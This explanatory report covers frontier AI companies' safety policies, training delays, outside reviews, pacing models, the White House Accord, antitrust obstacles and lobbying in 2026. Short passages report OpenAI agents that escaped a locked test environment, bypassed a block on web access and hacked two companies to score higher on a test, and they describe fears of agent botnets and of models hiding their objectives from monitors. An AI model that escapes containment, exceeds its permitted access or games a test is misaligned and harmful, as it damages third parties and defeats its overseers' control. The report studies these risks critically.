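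Anthropic has revised the policy three times since. In Version 3.1, in April 2026, it stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it says was already true. Under Version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. This revision matters most because it lets someone other than the managers demand a check, although a review still cannot stop a training run. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

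### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend partly on those of their rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. In it, the company described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Since October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy had similarly allowed the company to lower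 its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little if a criminal can get the same help from another. This is convincing for misuse but much less so for loss of control, where every badly controlled model adds its own danger. Suppose five companies each have a model with an independent 2% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is then 9.6%. One company can lower this to 7.8% by eliminating the danger from its own model, even if the other four do nothing.

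The clauses also leave the decision to the company that would benefit from it. OpenAI's conditions are stricter because they include a public announcement, which would let outsiders object. But OpenAI would still be judging, under commercial pressure, whether its own change was harmless.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders expected competition to spread good practice as well as bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Anthropic also publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can copy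 them.

The race to the top requires Anthropic to be at or near the front, because people pay more attention to a leader. Amodei acknowledges the tension, since being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that believes in this strategy therefore has a safety reason to build more capable models. From outside, that reason looks the same as the ordinary commercial one.

Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between companies. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies now use classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic counts all this as a success of its policy. The laws matter most because they also bind companies that would not have copied these practices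 voluntarily.

It is harder to tell how much of this Anthropic caused. The British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, many of them jointly committed to doing so. Companies might have written frameworks for those reasons alone. The story about job candidates comes only from Amodei, who has a stake in it, and nobody has published data on how often a rival changed a practice after losing a recruit.

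The practices that spread also required fairly little of the companies. A framework takes staff time and a classifier uses some computing power, but neither keeps a model off the market for long. Anthropic had hoped that if one of its models crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes that this mostly failed. Copying can also loosen standards, and the exceptions for competitors appeared in all three companies' frameworks within about six months.

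Benton (2026) is more pessimistic in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writing that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Amodei also calls the race to the bottom "very real", but he and Benton differ on which force is stronger, and the evidence on hiring is too limited to settle that.

### Six weeks of delay

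On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its makers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

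*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, the delay could use up much of a lead. But Anthropic lost no immediate sales, since its current models remained available.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. If a new model arrived every four months, researchers would be unable to use the newest one for about a ninth of the time, and they could use the previous one in the meantime. Amodei suggests that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A company that would accept a long wait under a common rule but only a short one alone is behaving as Gan's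 model predicts.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers discuss risk, argued about whether the delay was real. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public lie. Roger Dearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers as a further sacrifice.

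The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing provides firmer support. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on 19 November that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors. A company can be liable for false statements to investors, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay. The disclosure doesn't show how much time or money Anthropic lost, because investors did not learn when the training run would otherwise have been ready to start. Anthropic also gave them a narrower reason for the delay, which was to protect the weights from theft. A company that cared only about profit would want that protection too, since the weights are its most valuable property.

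### Twice the speed

Less than four weeks before Amodei's announcement, METR reported that Anthropic's development had sped up sharply. While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its staff worked on the review from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

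METR's main measurement uses an index that combines results on many tests of AI capability into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

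METR's researchers were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in AI development. They guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from speeding up further over the next year.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply well to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed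 most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That might be a safety measure, but it also protects trade secrets.

The two findings are compatible, since METR's study ended in October and the delay began in November. Anthropic may have slowed partly because it had seen how fast it was going. But the delay was small compared with the acceleration. At twice the old pace, a year brings one extra year of progress, measured at the earlier rate. Anthropic delayed only pretraining. Even if it had stopped all work on capabilities for six weeks, it would have lost only about 0.23 years of that progress, less than a quarter of the gain.

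### What outside reviewers found

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, which became more important after the company dropped its promise to pause. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the first report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report did not address the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before it could automate it. Six months later, METR concluded that such a speedup was happening at Anthropic.

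In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

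If METR is right, the risk was low in July less because Anthropic was careful than because of a limit the company was working quickly to remove. However, the review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Letting such criticism appear about four weeks before a share sale is some evidence of good faith, though a veto would also have embarrassed the company if it had become public.

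In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Chan and Huamani report METR's view that the public version of the August report understated how much development was speeding up. Anthropic still faced the ambiguity it had cited in February as a reason to abandon fixed thresholds, and it still had an incentive to resolve that ambiguity in its own favour.

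### What investors were told

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in mid-November. A listing would probably increase the pressure to put profit first, which the company's legal structure is meant to resist. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders.

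Outside investors therefore cannot vote the managers out for delaying a model. They can still sell their shares, which would make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The company needs fast-growing revenue to meet those commitments, and its revenue depends on having competitive models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to hold back a release would survive a missed revenue target, which has not yet been tested.

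Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that insurers might be unable to cover a disaster (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as the models get better at hiding their objectives. The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). These warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's statements about its own plans are more useful. By November it was telling investors that safety measures might slow it down against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

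Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, was more critical of the October filing, which he thought played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay partly contradicts that prediction. But Mowshowitz found that the business plan centres on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. METR published its measurement of that process about a week later.

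### The resignations

Several employees decided that their companies were not doing enough about safety. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

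OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's departure by giving a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. Amodei published an essay four days after the resignation urging the industry to slow down. Both companies disagreed with their critics about whether a company that takes the danger seriously should carry on, but neither denied that the danger was serious.

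People who resign over safety have seen how decisions are made, and they usually give up money to speak, so their sincerity is easier to believe than a chief executive's. But they are a small, self-selected group, and colleagues who think the company behaves well have little reason to say so publicly. Benton thinks Anthropic has been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An employee of one company can offer only an informed opinion on how it compares with another.

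### What the record says about motive

Most of this record is weak evidence of companies' motives, because a company with different motives might have done the same things. A company that cared only about profit might publish a framework to please regulators, guard its weights to protect its property, and warn investors to avoid lawsuits. It might also have dropped the promise to pause, but so might a company that cared a great deal about safety and believed that more reckless rivals would take its place.

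Dearnaley makes this second possibility precise in a LessWrong comment. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets to very powerful AI first, and 60% if someone else does. Stopping while others continue would then be a mistake, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The weakness of the argument is that every company can make it. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three will feel justified in racing, even though at least two are wrong about being the most careful.

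Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by profit alone. It moved more than 100 technical employees away from capability work during a close race. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking stands like these at substantial cost, but still considers its safety culture inadequate. Such acts may later help its reputation and recruitment, an assumption behind the race to the top. They are therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept some losses for its principles, though it is hard to infer from them how large a loss it would accept.

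A company's actions are a better guide than its motives to how much delay it will accept for safety. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay when it was near the front of the field and had plenty of cash, but it withdrew a promise that might have required it to stop for much longer. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside safety assessor who works inside a company with employee-like access, could make the next such case easier to judge by recording when a training run was ready to start and who decided to hold it back.

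## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Anthropic delayed its next AI model by at least six weeks without any promise that its competitors would do the same. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all companies to slow down would not hold. But real companies can watch their rivals and change course during a race, which may make such a promise easier to keep.

### When restraint pays

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold represents what alignment research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold.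 Above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

Until then, each unit of capability that a company adds raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance. They can race, always going at full speed, or pace, moving up together with the threshold. A company ahead may pause to let the other catch up. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold.

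| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the companies get when both race rather than both pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, both are better off racing, so they have no collective-action problem and no reason to make a pact. The public may still want them to slow down, because the model includes only the companies' lost profits. Only an outsider can fix this externality problem.

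The upper limit is the growth a company loses by slowing down while its rival races on. The rival's progress hurts the company either way, so it doesn't count toward this loss. When the hazard is greater than this limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing is no longer stable.

When the effective hazard is between the two limits, each company wants to pace if the other will and race if it won't, as in a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. By the paper's formulas, each company's future is worth 0.40 times its starting profits if both pace, but only 0.345 times if both race. A company with a small lead would rather race at once than wait for a rival that never slows down and then have to race anyway, which would give it 0.340.

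A pact in this middle region does not need fines, because each company's threat to race forever if the other breaks the pact can be enough to restrain both. The pact does have to convince each company that the other will start slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all favour pacing. A pact is also easier to reach early, because once capabilities are far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that even companies willing to pace keep racing.

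The model assumes that both companies know exactly where the threshold is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments based on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies are at least as uncertain, since Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. Each company would then know more about what the others would do, though still not where the threshold is.

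### What rivals can see

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting a company see its rival's progress only after a delay. A company that breaks the pact can then race unnoticed for the whole delay, and it keeps the lead it gained even if its rival starts racing too.

In the same example, if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, breaking the pact is worth 0.345 when the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 when it takes very long to notice. Pacing is worth 0.40, so the pact survives a short delay but not a long one. The pact fails even without a delay if the hazard is low enough, and survives any delay if it is high enough. Between those levels, companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to do this.

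Armstrong and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their model, a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Three assumptions explain most of the difference. Their teams choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by choosing less safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other as they go. Armstrong's race also ends with a winner, while in the newer model both companies keep earning profits until a disaster. The older model also treats each team's capability as fixed from the start, so seeing it doesn't show how a rival is behaving. In the newer model, a company's capability is the sum of its past choices of speed, so a rival who sees it can tell whether the company has kept its word.

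Openness should therefore help as long as companies expect a long contest and have time to react. If one company is about to win something decisive, the older result may be the better guide.

### The letter and the call

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). An accident at OpenAI made the subject more urgent. On 21 July the company revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. It paused its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development"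 so that society can adapt.

A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies signed it (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures. The signatories worried that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*).

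The letter asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easy to sign. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

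Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time to slow down had come. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

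Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the first step corresponds to shortening the delay before rivals can notice cheating, and the second corresponds to the pact itself.

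Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed agreement the same day, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement between rivals but notes that other forces were still pushing for speed. One was President Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation within days. The leaders had agreed that a slower pace would be good, but had not said how slow it should be, when it should start, or who would check.

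### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord calls on companies to adopt four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

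1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

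The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties, deadlines or limit on speed. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

The first argument for the Accord is that a president who had just rejected regulation agreed to outside audits, as did companies that had not joined Anthropic in inviting embedded evaluators. The third and fourth layers require people outside management to look for problems, and the regular meetings let the companies work out common tests. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

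Critics can point out that companies already do most of what the Accord calls for. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that such safeguards do not always work. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to block its web access. The Accord may also make stronger measures seem unnecessary. Basu writes that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as though the job were done.

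The Accord's main weakness as a way to achieve a slowdown is that auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival still can't see what the company is building or how fast. The Accord may make each company more careful, but it gives none of them a reason to expect the others to slow down, and Gan predicts that they won't.

Earlier voluntary commitments suggest which promises companies keep. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. That July, seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to test models for security before release and share information about risks. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model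 if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

The leading American companies did publish frameworks, but they have been worse at keeping the promise to stop. Anthropic dropped its version of that promise in February 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Companies have been better at keeping promises that take staff time than promises that could put them behind rivals. The Accord mainly involves promises that take staff time.

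### Why a pact on speed may be illegal

Even if the companies trusted each other, their lawyers might tell them not to agree. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists to stop rivals from making deals that harm customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a pact to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one.

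The companies might not win under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and a court cannot decide that one industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by safety tests, since the harms of frontier AI could be catastrophic and fall mainly on outsiders. But a company that relied on that sympathy could face years of litigation and triple damages. A friendly federal government would not fully protect it, because state attorneys general can also sue.

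The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a company stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 covers only agreements. If they all sign a contract to pause, the risk is high. In a middle option, each company separately hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a contract, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

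Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a partial way around this, because in it companies can pace themselves by watching and responding to each other. Each company decides alone, and American courts do not treat similar behaviour by itself as an agreement. The move from racing to pacing is difficult, because one company has to signal that it is willing to slow down and the others have to answer. Subscribers to four AI services have already sued over an exchange of this kind.

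### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the parent of Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. According to Huamani, they argue that the essay and the supportive replies amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer says private deals between profit-seeking companies are the wrong way to control a dangerous technology.

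No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the claim looks difficult to prove. An essay and three public replies are weak evidence of an agreement unless the companies also settled terms in private, and plaintiffs seeking damages normally have to show that they lost something. METR found that Anthropic's development was speeding up through October. The six-week delay came later, and Anthropic presented it as its own decision.

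Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, though. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from legal uncertainty is hard to see, because it consists of joint projects that companies shrink, postpone or never begin.

### Standards and speed limits

Much of the disagreement about the law comes from treating agreements on how to test models for dangerous capabilities the same as agreements on how fast to build models and when to release them. Amodei's second step included both kinds. The table compares the main options, drawing mostly on Felstead.

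| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in the United States | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| A company slows down alone | Little, since there is no agreement | Rivals may or may not follow |
| Companies agree on common safety tests | Usually moderate or low | None directly |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | Pauses after a failed test |
| Companies agree directly to pause or limit speed | High | Direct, if they comply |
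| A law requires all of them to stop at a threshold | Very little | Direct, if the government enforces it |

Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman's position makes most sense for shared tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already evaluated each other's models in 2025, but an article in Lawfare notes that they used only publicly released models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. To trust a pact, rivals would most need to see each other's unreleased models.

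A standard that bars companies from releasing a model until it passes a test also limits output, especially if the test takes months. Sharing information can break the law by itself. ProMarket raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large companies share technical data and get access to an advanced Anthropic model to secure their systems. Companies outside the group don't get that access. A safety standard written by the leading companies could shut out smaller competitors in the same way.

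### A waiver or clearer guidance

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let companies talk but not agree on a speed. Companies later seem to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. By calling the bid "moat-digging", the administration implied that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

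Others were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they accept that safety talks could take place under the right structure. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A company might make both requests to escape a race by whatever means, or to protect its position, so the requests are weak evidence of its motive.

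Congress had been less hostile earlier in 2026, when senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies at one stage of the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Several suggested that companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would object. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because the technology changes every few months and an agency can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. The Chamber published only a handful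 of anonymous answers, so they don't establish what antitrust specialists in general believe.

The two agencies are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked them to treat safety testing and standards as a separate category. Felstead wants the guidelines to specify when a pause would fall under the more lenient rule of reason. Guidance on testing would be easier to write and would remove an excuse for not starting to collaborate on it. Guidance on pauses would matter more for slowing AI development, but it would not bind the courts, so subscribers could still sue.

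Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely in the near term. Unlike a pact, such a law would bind companies that do not want to slow down.

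## How do AI companies shape the rules that bind them?

AI companies help decide what a law on pausing AI would say, even though it would bind them. They can pay for lobbyists and election campaigns, and they know the technology better than most of the officials who regulate it.

The danger is regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule or a regulator to serve their interests instead of restraining them. A captured rule can be too weak, for example if it requires an audit but lets each company pick a lenient auditor. It can also be strict in a way that shuts out smaller rivals. Suppose complying with a rule costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million. The large company might therefore support the rule, or even ask for a stricter one.

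An AI company can influence rules without capturing the people who write them. A company that tells legislators a safety test doesn't work may be right, and it may be the only party that has tried the test.

### Four ways to influence a rule

AI companies pay lobbyists to put their case to officials. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, spent more than $24 million in 2024. These totals exclude lobbying of state governments, which have passed most American AI laws.

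Expertise gives companies influence even when they don't ask for anything. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, who said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that AI companies had made to the Biden administration. Governments had few other sources of workable safety measures, but relying on those promises meant starting from measures the companies had already accepted.

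Some companies go further and help write the text. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described doing so in a long post in early December 2026, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill that the large AI companies strongly disliked. Amodei thought the governor would veto it unless at least one of them was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. The legislature adopted many of the amendments, which weakened the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, but the governor vetoed the bill anyway. The letter can be read as regulatory capture or as a compromise that nearly worked, because it made the bill both weaker and easier to pass.

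The last method is to threaten to leave or to withhold a product. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. Such a threat is hard to believe because the EU market is so large. Governments may worry more about losing a company of their own. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral and a former French minister for digital affairs, warned in 2023 that the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus notes that France had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in arguing that these models should be covered by voluntary self-regulation. The final Act still included binding duties for them.

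### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 and opposed candidates who wanted stricter rules. Public First started a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept investigation (Sledge, 2026), reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

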